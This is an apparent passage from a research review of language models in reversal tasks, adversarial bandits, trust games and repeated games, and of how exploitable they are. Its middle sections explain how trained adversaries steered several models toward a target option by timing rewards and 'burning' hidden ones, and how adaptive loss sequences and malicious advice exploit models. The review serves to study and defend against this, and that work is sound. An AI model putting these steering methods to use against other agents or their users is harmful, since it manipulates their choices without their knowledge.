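However, *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* points out that a loss on one planet also raises the other's value, and concludes that such updating helps players respond to change. The results for the three language models fit that view better. Gemini and GPT-5.2, with κ values between 0.71 and 0.88, adapted faster than DeepSeek, whose values were 0.40 and 0.55.

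It's also doubtful that this task can measure κ. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, simulated 100 players with known parameters and tried to estimate those parameters from the players' choices. The correlation between the true and estimated κ was at most 0.08. The simulated players resembled people rather than LLMs, and an average over 200 runs may be more dependable than an estimate for one player. Even so, small differences in κ mean little.

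### People at a screen and models limited to one letter

The human figures also come from Schaaf and colleagues' study. Its final sample was 47 online workers in the United States. They chose between a circle and a square under the same switching rule, and gained or lost five cents on each trial. They received much the same warnings about changes and noisy feedback as the models did.

The comparison favours people in that Schaaf and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the better option less than 55% of the time, while Wang and colleagues kept every run of every model. DeepSeek's average in the fixed order was well below that cutoff. *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026) compared two physical forms of the same reversal task and found that the form biased people's choices. A lose-shift rate of 0.50 is therefore only a rough reference point for human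 behaviour.

The one-letter answer is a more serious limit on what the experiment shows about language models, because it left no room for visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues report the models' sampling settings but don't say whether any model used hidden reasoning. A model that can write "three losses in a row, so the odds may have changed" before answering might behave quite differently.

Another recent test has the same limit. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave players four nonsense words, each with a correct answer of "left" or "right". Occasionally, all four answers flipped at once without warning. Feedback was always accurate, so a player who got one word wrong could work out that the other three had flipped too.

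People made this inference in a larger share of sessions than the models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In sessions with the inference, people got the next word right more than 90% of the time and models about 80%. Zeng and Wang had sorted the sessions by accuracy on that word, which guaranteed a quick recovery in this group, though they see the result as a striking similarity between people and models. The commercial models had only 27 sessions in total.

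### Tests that leave room to reason

Zhang and colleagues, whose two-armed task appeared earlier, also ran a four-armed test with changing odds over 300 rounds, in which they could turn the models' reasoning on or off. The arms' average rewards started at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then drifted at random while being pulled back towards 50, so an arm's distance from 50 typically halved in about 42 rounds. The researchers compared 15 runs of each model setting with 31 people.

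Drifting odds require more exploration than the planet game does. The two planets' odds always add up to 100%, so a run of losses on one is evidence in favour of the other. The four drifting arms are independent, so the player has to go back and check the neglected ones.

People had the lowest regret. Without reasoning, the models accumulated regret much faster than people did. Reasoning reduced it substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level and did better than the standard algorithms, but the comparison with the algorithms is weak because UCB and Thompson sampling assume fixed odds. Like UCB, the models tended to favour the leading arm most strongly around round 50, before they had seen much evidence of change. People's behaviour was steadier.

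The task seems to need directed exploration, the tendency to try the arm one knows least about, but in the fitted formula this stayed far below the human level even with more thinking. It was negative for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with written reasoning, meaning they avoided uncertain arms. The models may have reached low regret because their more random choices sometimes took them back to neglected arms, but the study didn't test what caused the improvement.

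*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered more models, 16 in all, including the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. It used three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. In one task, one option always gave a reward and the other never did, and the two swapped every two trials. A player who switches options after each loss loses the first trial of every pair and wins the second, and so collects half of the rewards. A player who spots the pattern can collect nearly all of them, but none of the models spotted it.

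The same benchmark includes a noisy task in which the odds reverse once, halfway through, but its scoring makes the results hard to use. Li and colleagues compared a moving average of the model's choices with the true reward odds. When the better option pays 80% of the time, a model scores best by choosing it 80% of the time, although it would earn more by choosing it every time.

Weak evidence suggests that newer reasoning models do better. In the card-sorting test of *S1CogBench*, Claude models that could think before answering were right on 64% to 66% of decisions, while the open models were right on 19% to 43%. Those figures come from only 74 decisions taken from two people's sessions, and the groups differ in more than their use of reasoning.

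A search found no test that exposed GPT-5.2 or a later model to noisy reversals and also let it reason, so it is unclear how much of the rigidity seen in the planet game would remain under those conditions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) gives some reason to expect an improvement, because it found that more reasoning effort often, though not always, helped agents adapt to altered conditions in computer tasks.

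## Experiments in which an adversary sets the rewards

In the reversal tasks, the odds changed according to a fixed rule that was not designed to exploit the player's mistakes. An adversary that sets the rewards has its own goal and can time each reward to fit the player's habits. If a player rarely leaves an option after a loss, the adversary may have to steer it only once to the option the adversary wants it to choose.

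### A method built for people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an adversary, a program that steers people's choices. Other researchers later applied the method to language models. In the main task, a person chose between two squares on a screen 100 times, and a smiling or sad face showed whether each choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary secretly set which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make the person choose a target square as often as possible.

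The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't reward only the target square. Once a square had received 25 rewards, the software allowed no more. If the adversary had assigned too few to a square as the rounds ran out, the software put a reward on that square in every remaining round.

An adversary needs far more practice than human volunteers can provide, so Dezfouli and colleagues let it practise on a simulated person:

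1. They took records of 484 people who had played the game without this adversary.
2. They trained a small recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. Such a network has an internal state, here at most ten numbers, that it updates after every choice and reward.
3. They trained the adversary by reinforcement learning to steer this predictor. In each round it saw the predictor's state, the round number and the rewards assigned so far, and then put a reward on the target, the other square, both or neither. It earned a point whenever the predictor chose the target.
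4. They ran the adversary against real people. The predictor no longer made choices. It followed the person's choices and kept the adversary informed about what the person would probably do next.

The 157 people who faced the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal numbers of rewards. The adversary did slightly better against the predictor, at 76%. The predictor can be wrong when an adversary pushes a player into situations that never arose in the recorded games, which is partly why the researchers kept its network small.

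They also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. This adversary steered Q-learning to the target 73% of the time, but it steered the simulated person there only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on people steered Q-learning to the target only 55% of the time. Each adversary had learned to use the habits of one kind of player, so an attacker needs records of the kind of player it wants to steer.

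An adversary may not need to watch its victim, though. In another experiment, people pressed a key for a common signal and held back for a rare one. The adversary could only reorder the signals, without seeing the person's responses. Average errors over 350 trials rose from 9.5 to 11.7.

### Steering four language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same four steps to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*. They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who measured directed exploration, and three of them later ran the planet games described above. As in those games, the models looked for gold on Planet X or Planet Y, and each prompt listed the previous choices and results.

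The researchers first recorded ordinary games in which each planet gave a reward with probability 0.25. They ran GPT-4 100 times and the other models 200 times, with 100 rounds per run. They then trained a separate predictor and adversary for each model. The target was always Planet X, and the adversary again had to assign 25 rewards to each planet.

| Model | Chose X in ordinary games | Chose X against the adversary | Reduction in choices of Y |
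|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | 84% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | 87% |

In ordinary games, GPT-3.5 and Gemini-1.5 preferred Y, so the adversary had to reverse that preference. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 stuck firmly to one planet within a run, X in some runs and Y in others. For these two, the adversary mainly had to make sure the early rounds led them to X.

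GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the hardest to steer, and its 68% is close to the 70% for people. Its play was also the most like people's. It changed planets after a reward about as often as people did, while the other three models did so much less often. After a loss, it switched less often than people by about 10 to 17 percentage points, and the other three did so by about 35 to 46 points. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, but the pattern fits the idea that an agent is easier to steer if it rarely switches.

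Switching aside, people were harder targets because Dezfouli and colleagues had to predict strangers from the records of other people, whereas an attacker who wants to steer a commercial model can practise on that same model. The 200 recorded runs required 20,000 short answers, which anyone with access to the model could collect.

### Hiding the other planet's rewards

The adversary's main problem is the 25 rewards it has to put on Y. It can hide most of them because the game gives bandit feedback, meaning that if the model chooses X while Y holds a reward, the model never sees that reward. Both studies call this "burning" a reward.

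In the sample runs that Zhang and colleagues describe, the adversary first assigns many rewards to X, often in consecutive rounds, until the model prefers it. It then spaces these rewards out to save some for later. Once the model seems settled on X, the adversary uses up the rewards for Y, when the model is unlikely to collect them. If the model starts to move away from X, the adversary rewards X again to bring it back.

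This works better the more consistently the model chooses X. Suppose a model chooses X 95% of the time, and the adversary spreads the 25 rewards for Y over random rounds. The model will receive about one of them on average, while a player who chooses X 70% of the time would receive seven or eight. An adversary that predicts choices well lowers these numbers further by placing the rewards in the rounds when the player is least likely to choose Y.

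Even a player who switches often is vulnerable if the switching is regular. In one simulation by Dezfouli and colleagues, the player tended to try the other square, find nothing and return to the target in the next round. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square in the round when the player returned to the target, so the player missed it.

GPT-3.5 stayed harder to control because it started switching again when the rewards for X ran out. The other three models rarely left X once they had settled there, even though most visits earned no reward.

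### Why stickiness helps the adversary

With 25 rewards for about 95 visits to X, the adversary can reward roughly one visit in four. The model will therefore often go several visits in a row without a reward, and it has to keep choosing X anyway. In the reversal task, DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted after only 4% of losses. An agent with this lose-shift rate stays through three losses in a row with probability 0.96³, or about 0.88. An agent that shifts after half of its losses, as people did in that task, stays with probability 0.5³, or about 0.13. The adversary would have to reward the second agent much more often to keep it on X.

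But an agent that shifted after 4% of all losses, whichever option it had chosen, would also be hard to move to the target. If it started on Y, it would leave after 25 losses on average. Gemini-1.5, which preferred Y in ordinary games, chose it in only six of the 100 rounds against the adversary. It must have left Y quickly when Y gave no reward, then stayed on X after X had given one.

That fits the ordinary games, in which GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 explored at the start and settled soon after a first reward. A single average lose-shift rate does not show this difference between early and late play. The adversary exploits the agents' tendency to commit lastingly to an option after a little early success. The same tendency makes them settle on a wrong option when the reward odds stay constant.

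The adversary could steer the models without reducing the gold they collected. Each planet held exactly 25 rewards, so a model would collect 25 whether it always chose X or always chose Y. Ordinary regret, which compares a model's total with that of the best single planet, would be zero in both cases. The percentages in the table therefore measure how far the adversary controlled the models' choices, and are a poor measure of lost rewards.

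An adversary may want only this control. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) points out that the adversary may not be trying to maximise regret, and that its target need not be the arm with the worst average reward. For example, a seller gains if an agent recommends its product over an equally good one, even if the agent's users lose nothing. If the target were the worse option, steering would also reduce the agent's rewards. The planets were equal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would be as easy to steer towards a worse option.

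Standard bandit algorithms share this weakness. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a long line of work showing that attackers can manipulate them through their rewards, observations or actions. The adversaries' degree of control over three of the language models stands out, although the adversaries and players differed too much for an exact comparison with the 73% for Q-learning.

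A player who flipped a coin in every round would choose X half the time and expect 25 rewards, whatever the adversary did. But it would learn nothing, so it would miss out on rewards wherever one option is better. A more useful defence is to settle on the better option and check the other at random times. If the adversary can't predict the checks, it can't safely use up rewards where the player won't collect them.

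### The trust game

Zhang and colleagues also used a game in which the adversary could take money from the models. In each of the ten rounds, the model receives 20 units and decides how many to invest with a partner, the trustee. The experimenter triples the investment, and the trustee sends back 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled sum. A 25% repayment loses the model money, because an investment of 10 becomes 30 and only 7.5 comes back. A 50% repayment gives a profit of half the investment.

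A model that never invests ends the game with 200 units and the trustee with none. If the model invests everything and the trustee always returns half, both end with 300. The model therefore needs some trust to do well, but the trustee can exploit that trust.

The researchers first recorded 200 games per model against a trustee who chose repayments at random. They then trained two adversaries to play the trustee. The MAX adversary tried to maximize its own earnings, while the FAIR adversary tried to equalize the two players' total earnings. Each adversary played 50 games against each model. The human results come from the study by Dezfouli and colleagues.

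Against people, the MAX adversary began with generous repayments to gain their trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned 273 units from people on average, and the version trained on GPT-3.5 earned 377 from that model. To earn that much, the adversary needed GPT-3.5 to invest at least 126 of its 200 units, even if it repaid nothing.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested little, which limited what the adversary could take. They rarely invested more than 10 units, even when the random trustee had just returned 80% or more. Their MAX adversaries had to make high repayments from time to time to keep them investing, and finished with less than the models did. Gemini-1.5 was more willing to invest and earned 224 units, while its adversary earned 205. These totals imply that Gemini-1.5 invested about 11 units per round and got back about 40% of the tripled money, slightly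 more than the third it needed to break even.

A model can finish ahead of the adversary without playing well, since one that never invests wins by 200 to 0. Against the FAIR adversary, people recognised a fair partner and kept their investments high, and both sides earned a lot. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 steadily reduced their investments even when they received moderate repayments, so both sides earned less. The adversary couldn't always correct this by being generous. If the model invests less than five units in a round, it keeps more than 15 and the adversary has less than 15 even before repaying anything, so any repayment widens the gap.

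DeepSeek-V3 also adjusted its investments least in response to the random trustee's repayments. Its protection against the MAX adversary may therefore have come more from paying little attention to any partner than from noticing a bad one. Gemini-1.5 adjusted its investments most. It invested more with the FAIR adversary after high early repayments, and it earned more than the MAX adversary.

Models that resisted the adversary in one task didn't necessarily resist it in the other. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 all chose the adversary's planet more than 90% of the time, but they finished the trust game ahead of the MAX adversary. GPT-3.5 resisted best in the planet task but lost the most as an investor in the trust game. Zhang and colleagues attribute these losses to the same willingness to explore that had helped it in the planet task. But they also report that GPT-3.5 kept investing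 heavily after receiving little or nothing, which suggests a cause closer to a fixed habit than to exploration. A habit helps the adversary when it serves the adversary's goal, as high investment or staying on X does, and protects the model when it works against that goal, as low investment does.

### Loss sequences that punish a simple rule

Park and colleagues tested models in 2024 using formulas for the losses instead of a trained adversary. Some of the formulas were known to defeat simple algorithms. In every round, GPT-4 stated a probability for each of two actions and then saw the losses of both. With this full feedback, an adversary can't hide either action's loss, so the model only has to predict the next losses or avoid being predicted itself.

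GPT-4 did well on ordinary loss sequences, in which the losses were random, followed a steady trend or rose and fell in waves. Its regret was usually similar to that of standard no-regret algorithms and sometimes lower. Its regret also grew slowly in most repeated games with other models, whose choices affected its losses but which were not instructed to harm it.

The researchers used two tests to decide whether regret was growing more slowly than the number of rounds. One checks whether the average regret per round falls more often than it rises. A run of 25 rounds has 24 such changes, and if rises and falls were equally likely, 17 or more falls would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The other fits a curve of the form t^β to the regret and checks whether β is below 1.

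An agent can pass both tests without being no-regret. Suppose its regret after t rounds is 2t + 10. Its average regret per round, 2 + 10/t, falls in every round, and the fitted β is below 1, but the agent keeps adding two units of regret per round. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the first test is weaker than the claim they want to check.

They also tested losses that changed over time, measuring performance by dynamic regret, which compares the agent's loss with that of the best action in each round. Over 25 rounds of gradual change, GPT-4's dynamic regret averaged 12.6, compared with about 36 for standard algorithms that periodically restarted. When the losses flipped at three random moments, GPT-4 averaged 30 and the algorithms again averaged about 36. Results varied so much between sequences that this smaller gap means little.

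GPT-4 did worse when it saw only the loss of the action it had drawn. After abrupt flips, its dynamic regret was 35.9, about the same as the algorithms', and its average regret did not fall reliably in the first test (p = 0.42). The paper names only GPT-3.5 as an exception to slow growth in regret in these experiments, but by that test GPT-4 was also an exception.

They then turned to sequences designed to cause trouble:

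| Losses of the two actions | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|
| 10 and 0, swapping in every round after the first | Predicted the swaps and had low regret |
| 10 and 0, swapping for 100 or 200 rounds, after which the first action always loses 10 | Predicted the swaps and adjusted to the change when it saw the full history |
| Between 9 and 10 for one action and a shrinking loss for the other, swapping in every round | Showed no reliable sign of slowing regret |
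| 10 for whichever action GPT-4 considers more likely, 0 for the other | Showed no reliable sign of slowing regret |

The first sequence is a textbook trap for an algorithm that always follows the leader, meaning it picks the action with the lowest total loss so far. The two actions lose 5 and 0 in the first round, and in every later round the action with the lower total loses 10. GPT-4 avoided the trap by recognising the pattern. This is weak evidence that it can cope with an adversary, because a competent adversary would not use such a simple pattern.

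In the noisy sequence, the smaller loss is 25/t in round t, up to a maximum of 10. From the third round on, the better action alternates without exception, and by round 25 it loses only 1, while the other loses between 9 and 10. A player who noticed the alternation could do better than by choosing the same action every time. In 20 repetitions, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo could recognise a pattern that repeated exactly, but apparently not the same alternation with changing numbers.

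No pattern helps against the adaptive adversary in the last row, because it chooses the losses after seeing GPT-4's probabilities. The earlier calculation shows that the only protection is to keep the two probabilities nearly equal, which neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo did reliably.

### Why summaries stopped helping

In the experiments with fixed odds, GPT-4 explored best in the five-button room when its prompt summarised each button's results. Summaries made it do worse on the sequence that swaps for a while and then stops. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 either the full list of losses or only each action's total. Its regret was lower than that of the standard algorithms when it saw the full list, but much higher when it saw only the totals.

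The difference comes from whether the order of the results matters. It doesn't matter when the odds are fixed. If a button has given a reward on six of ten presses, those two numbers are all the model can learn from the record about the button's odds. A summary provides them directly, so the model doesn't have to count through the full list and risk a mistake.

When the losses alternate between the two actions, only their order shows the pattern. After 50 rounds, both actions have a total loss of 250, so a model given only the totals has no basis for choosing between them. After 51 rounds, the totals are 260 and 250, and the action with the lower total is the one about to lose 10. The full list shows that the losses have swapped every round. A model that predicts the swaps can have negative regret, because the best single action still loses in half of the rounds.

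Totals also make a change harder to see. Suppose the swapping stops after 100 rounds, when each action has lost 500. Ten rounds later the totals are 600 and 500, which looks like a small difference, but the full list shows that one action lost in all of the last ten rounds. When GPT-4 had the full list, it adjusted after the change, and its regret then grew more slowly than with the totals. An adversary who knew that a harness kept only totals could build up a good record for one action and then make it lose for many rounds before the totals showed much of a change.

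Longer runs give weaker evidence in the same direction. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the totals in runs of 500 rounds. With one kind of random losses, its regret grew roughly as t^0.85, compared with t^0.6 or less for the standard algorithms. If those rates continued, a hundredfold increase in rounds would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 50 and the algorithms' by at most 16. The researchers noticed that GPT-4o did worse against the algorithms than models given the full list had, but its runs were also longer, so using totals may not be the only cause.

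With the full list, the model has to reread the whole history in every round, so the total amount of text it processes grows with the square of the number of rounds. Developers therefore have a reason to summarise the history in long runs, which are also the runs where conditions have time to change. A prompt could contain both the totals and the latest results in order, which would preserve short patterns and recent changes without adding much text.

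### What is known about newer models

All the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. A search found no studies that repeated the adversarial planet game, the trust game with trained adversaries or the hostile loss sequences on 2025 or 2026 models, so it is unclear how current systems would do.

The reversal task suggests that some of the stickiness remains. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 shifted after about 24% of losses in that task, and an agent with that rate would stay through three losses in a row about 44% of the time. An adversary could hold such an agent on a target more easily than a person, but much less easily than DeepSeek-V3.2. However, those models had to answer with a single letter, and a model that can reason first might easily spot the noisy alternation that GPT-4 missed.

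Reasoning would help less with burned rewards, because the model's history does not record them. At most, the model could detect that X gave rewards often at first and then much less often, and try Y in response. If the adversary could predict this, it would assign no reward to Y in that round, and the result would be further evidence for staying on X.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests newer models in a related situation. Its adversary, GPT-5.4-mini, uses a record of past decisions to pick questions that should make a system built on GPT-5.4 accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. The adversary needs only a prompt describing its goal, not a trained predictor, so this kind of attack takes much less preparation than the method for people did. But the target is an algorithm that decides when to withhold GPT-5.4's answers, so the test doesn't measure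 how GPT-5.4 itself would explore.

In *Under the Influence* (2026), an adviser tries to influence agents through advice, without changing the rewards. The models averaged between 67% and 74% on the tasks without advice. Good advice raised the average to 91%, and malicious advice could also sway them. Yet when the models estimated the value of the advised actions, the estimates were positive on average for good advice and negative for malicious advice. An agent may therefore recognize bad advice and still be influenced by it.

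## Games against opponents who adapt

Unlike the adversary in the planet game, which controlled the rewards, an opponent in an ordinary game controls only its own moves, and each player's reward depends on both players' moves. The opponent can still profit from a predictable player, and exploitability measures how much.

### Mixed strategies and exploitability

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The agent wins 1 from its opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, the safe choice is a mixed strategy, a random choice with set probabilities. If both players show heads with probability 1/2, neither can do better by changing strategy while the other doesn't. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

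If the agent plays the mixed strategy x, its exploitability is the opponent's best possible gain over equilibrium:

exploitability(x) = max_b V(x, b) − V*

where V(x, b) is the opponent's average payoff from action b, and V* is its payoff in equilibrium. In matching pennies V* is zero. Suppose the agent shows heads 70% of the time. An informed opponent always shows tails, wins 1 with probability 0.7 and loses 1 with probability 0.3, and so gains 0.4 per round, or 40 over 100 rounds.

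This calculation assumes that the agent makes a new random choice each round, independent of earlier ones. An agent that alternates between heads and tails shows heads exactly half the time, but an opponent who spots the pattern wins every round. The agent therefore needs both the right probabilities and choices that can't be predicted from its past moves.

### Six models in a game with unequal prizes

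In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models on a version of matching pennies in which one prize can grow. Three are commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and three have public weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. The base prize is u, and k multiplies one of Row's prizes.

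| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row gets k × u, Column gets u | Row gets u, Column gets 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | Row gets u, Column gets 2u | Row gets 2u, Column gets u |

In equilibrium, each player's mixture has to make the other player indifferent between its two actions. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns pu + 2(1 − p)u from Left and 2pu + (1 − p)u from Right. These are equal when p = 1/2, whatever the value of k. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns qku + (1 − q)u from Top and qu + 2(1 − q)u from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. So when Row's prize rises, Row should play as before and Column should play Left less often.

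Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8 and u to $10, $100 or $1,000, though nobody received any money. Every decision was a one-off choice in a new conversation, against "another participant". The prompt listed all the prizes but didn't suggest randomising. Twelve versions of each prompt varied the letters used for the actions and their order.

When the models could reason before answering, all six chose Top in at least 95% of replies at k = 8, where equilibrium requires 50%. People make the same mistake, and 96% of them chose Top in the laboratory study from which Foster took the game. A Column player who expects this plays Right and earns almost 2u instead of 1.5u.

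At k = 2, the models chose Top about half the time because of the order in which the options were listed. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and Foster had listed each action first equally often. The average therefore resembled equilibrium play, even though anyone who could see the prompt could have predicted every choice.

To measure exploitability, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves, found the opponent's best single action against one half and calculated that action's payoff against the other. The table shows the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes. In the second condition, the models could call a randomiser, a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The last column shows how often they used it when k was 8.

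| Model | Gain without randomiser | Gain with randomiser | Used it at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5% | 3.9% | 56% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 38% |

For comparison, at k = 2 an opponent gains 13% against an agent that plays one action 70% of the time, and 33% against a fully predictable agent. With the randomiser, the gains against Haiku and Luna are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain against Haiku is negative because the action that worked best against half of its replies did slightly worse than equilibrium against the other half.

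A higher percentage doesn't mean that a model would lose more, because the two players' payoffs in this game don't add up to a constant. Without the randomiser, Gemini as Column always played Right at k = 8. The best reply, Bottom, raises Row's payoff by only 7% over equilibrium but cuts Gemini's by a third. Nemotron's figure is high partly because a Row player who predicts Left at k = 8 collects the prize of 8u. Nemotron chose the first-listed action in about 95% of its replies as Column, so Left was easy to predict whenever it was listed first.

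### Knowing the right mixture and producing it

The models could mostly solve for the equilibrium. Foster read 48 replies in which Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 or Haiku worked out an equilibrium mixture, and he coded 45 of the mixtures as correct. In all 48 replies, the model then argued for a single action, often the one with the larger equilibrium probability. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. Earlier studies that Foster reviews also found that models could state the equilibrium of a simple game without playing it.

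Many copies of a model make the same choice, so an opponent who has met one copy can predict the next. Two copies playing Row with the same prompt agreed at least 90% of the time, except for Gemini at k = 4, whereas two equilibrium players would agree half the time. A model's choice in a single game is more defensible, because in equilibrium both actions earn the same on average and one choice can't reveal a pattern.

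A separate task tested whether the models could randomise with given probabilities. The prompt told them to pick one letter with a stated probability, such as 2/3, and the other letter otherwise. When they reasoned without the randomiser, they almost always picked the more likely letter. Haiku and Gemini never picked the less likely letter in 960 replies each, though accurate mixing would have picked it about 166 times.

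Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error, from 9 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18 when it reasoned first. An immediate answer keeps some of the randomness with which a model picks its words, but a chain of reasoning usually reaches the same conclusion each time. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because it pushed the probabilities of choices in the game towards 1/2 even where the right probability was 1/8.

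Foster also showed the models their own earlier choices. Told to mix equally over ten decisions, five of the six moved close to 50%, but by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. In matching pennies for ±1, an opponent who always bet on a switch would gain between 0.6 and 0.98 per round against them, more than the 0.4 an opponent gains from an agent that draws independently with the wrong frequency. When the target was 1/3, Gemma 4 picked the letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, as if filling a quota. Independent draws would produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48.

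With the randomiser, the models drew a number and compared it with the stated probability. This cut the average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would cause.

In the game itself, where the models were not told the probability, the two models failed in different ways when given the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but hardly ever at higher values, where its reasoning still favored Top. Nemotron used it nearly every time but with the wrong probabilities. As Column at k = 8, it played Left in 31% of replies instead of 12.5%, so a Row player who always chose Top would earn 68% more than in equilibrium. That error and a smaller one at k = 4 account for nearly all of Nemotron's remaining exploitability. They would not necessarily reduce Nemotron's own payoff, since it would earn about 1.7u against that Row player, compared with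 1.5u in equilibrium.

Foster recommends stating the right probabilities, where they are known, as well as supplying the tool. His figures don't show how models perform against an opponent that adapts during play, because he calculated the opponent's best reply afterwards, from many answers to identical prompts. A live opponent would have to learn from fewer and more varied observations, while a model in a repeated game might change its strategy in response to losses.

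### Two rock-paper-scissors bots

Repeated play against a simple program tests the opposite skill, taking advantage of an opponent's habits. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 this way, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, Rock beats Scissors by 4 points to 0 and the other wins are 3 to 1, so the equilibrium is to play Paper half the time and Rock and Scissors a quarter of the time each.

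The models faced two bots with fixed rules. The table gives the average number of wins minus losses for the models and for people.

| Bot's move after it wins | Bot's move after it loses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its last move | Plays what beats its last move | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| Plays what loses to its last move | Repeats its last move | −6.4 | +6.4 |

The models did better than people against the bot that repeats its winning moves, but all except Claude 3.7 lost to the bot that repeats its losing moves. If the second bot plays Rock and loses to Paper, it plays Rock again, so a player who has won once can win every later round by repeating the winning move. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished 20 wins behind this bot.

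One possible explanation is that the models played as if their opponent would behave as people often do, keeping a winning move and changing a losing one. The bot that repeats its wins follows that pattern. Suppose a player has worked out the perfect reply to it. After the player's Paper beats the bot's Rock, the bot moves to Paper, so the player moves to Scissors and wins again. The other bot keeps a losing move and changes a winning one, so the same strategy loses every round after the first win. The bot stays on Rock and beats the player's Scissors. The player then expects Rock again and plays Paper, but the bot has moved to Scissors.

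Zheng and colleagues don't show that the models used this rule, and the scores are rough. Each model's average is a multiple of a third, which suggests that it rests on only about three matches. But the contrast between the bots shows that a good score against one opponent can come from an assumption that would lead to a bad score against another.

In matches between the models, the next move depended measurably on the last result in 63 of 126 sets of choices, as it did for 36 of 90 people. An opponent who learned this pattern could exploit it.

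### The prisoner's dilemma against 240 strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tests models against the largest set of opponents, 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma collected since Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the 1980s. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One of the strategies is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round.

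The models scored at least as well as the best classical strategies. They usually settled into cooperation with cooperative opponents and defected against hostile ones. They accumulated wins more slowly against strategies that adapt, which Singh and colleagues take as a hint of exploitable patterns.

The study is weak evidence for anything more precise. It doesn't name the models, and its statements about adaptation conflict. According to the introduction, models adapted more slowly than people when an opponent changed strategy mid-game, but in the results, models took 3.7 rounds to adapt and the ten human players took 5.4. The reported payoffs are also hard to reconcile with the rules. A player who cooperates 81% of the time can average at most about 3.4 points per round, since cooperating never yields more than 3, but the results table lists a payoff of 4.25 for such a player.

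Even a flawless tournament of this kind couldn't establish low exploitability, because a tournament score is an average over the opponents who took part, while exploitability depends on the most damaging opponent possible. Consider a forgiving strategy that defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. It does well in a field of strategies that never defect first. An opponent designed to exploit it would defect every second round, averaging 4 points per round and holding it to 1.5. Adding more cooperative strategies to the field would raise the forgiving strategy's score without making it less exploitable.

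The trained adversaries in the planet game and the trust game were designed opponents of this kind. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues trained an opponent against a particular model.

### From observation to belief to action

A model can lose a game because it misreads its opponent or because it acts badly on a correct reading. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate these two causes by examining the internals of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They used repeated games with two actions, a simplified poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor.

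The researchers mainly used a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict a hidden fact from the model's internal states, such as how often the opponent plays A. These states are long lists of numbers that the model produces as it processes a prompt, and the researchers recorded them just before the model chose its action. They call the probe's prediction the model's internal belief. They also asked the model to state the same fact in words.

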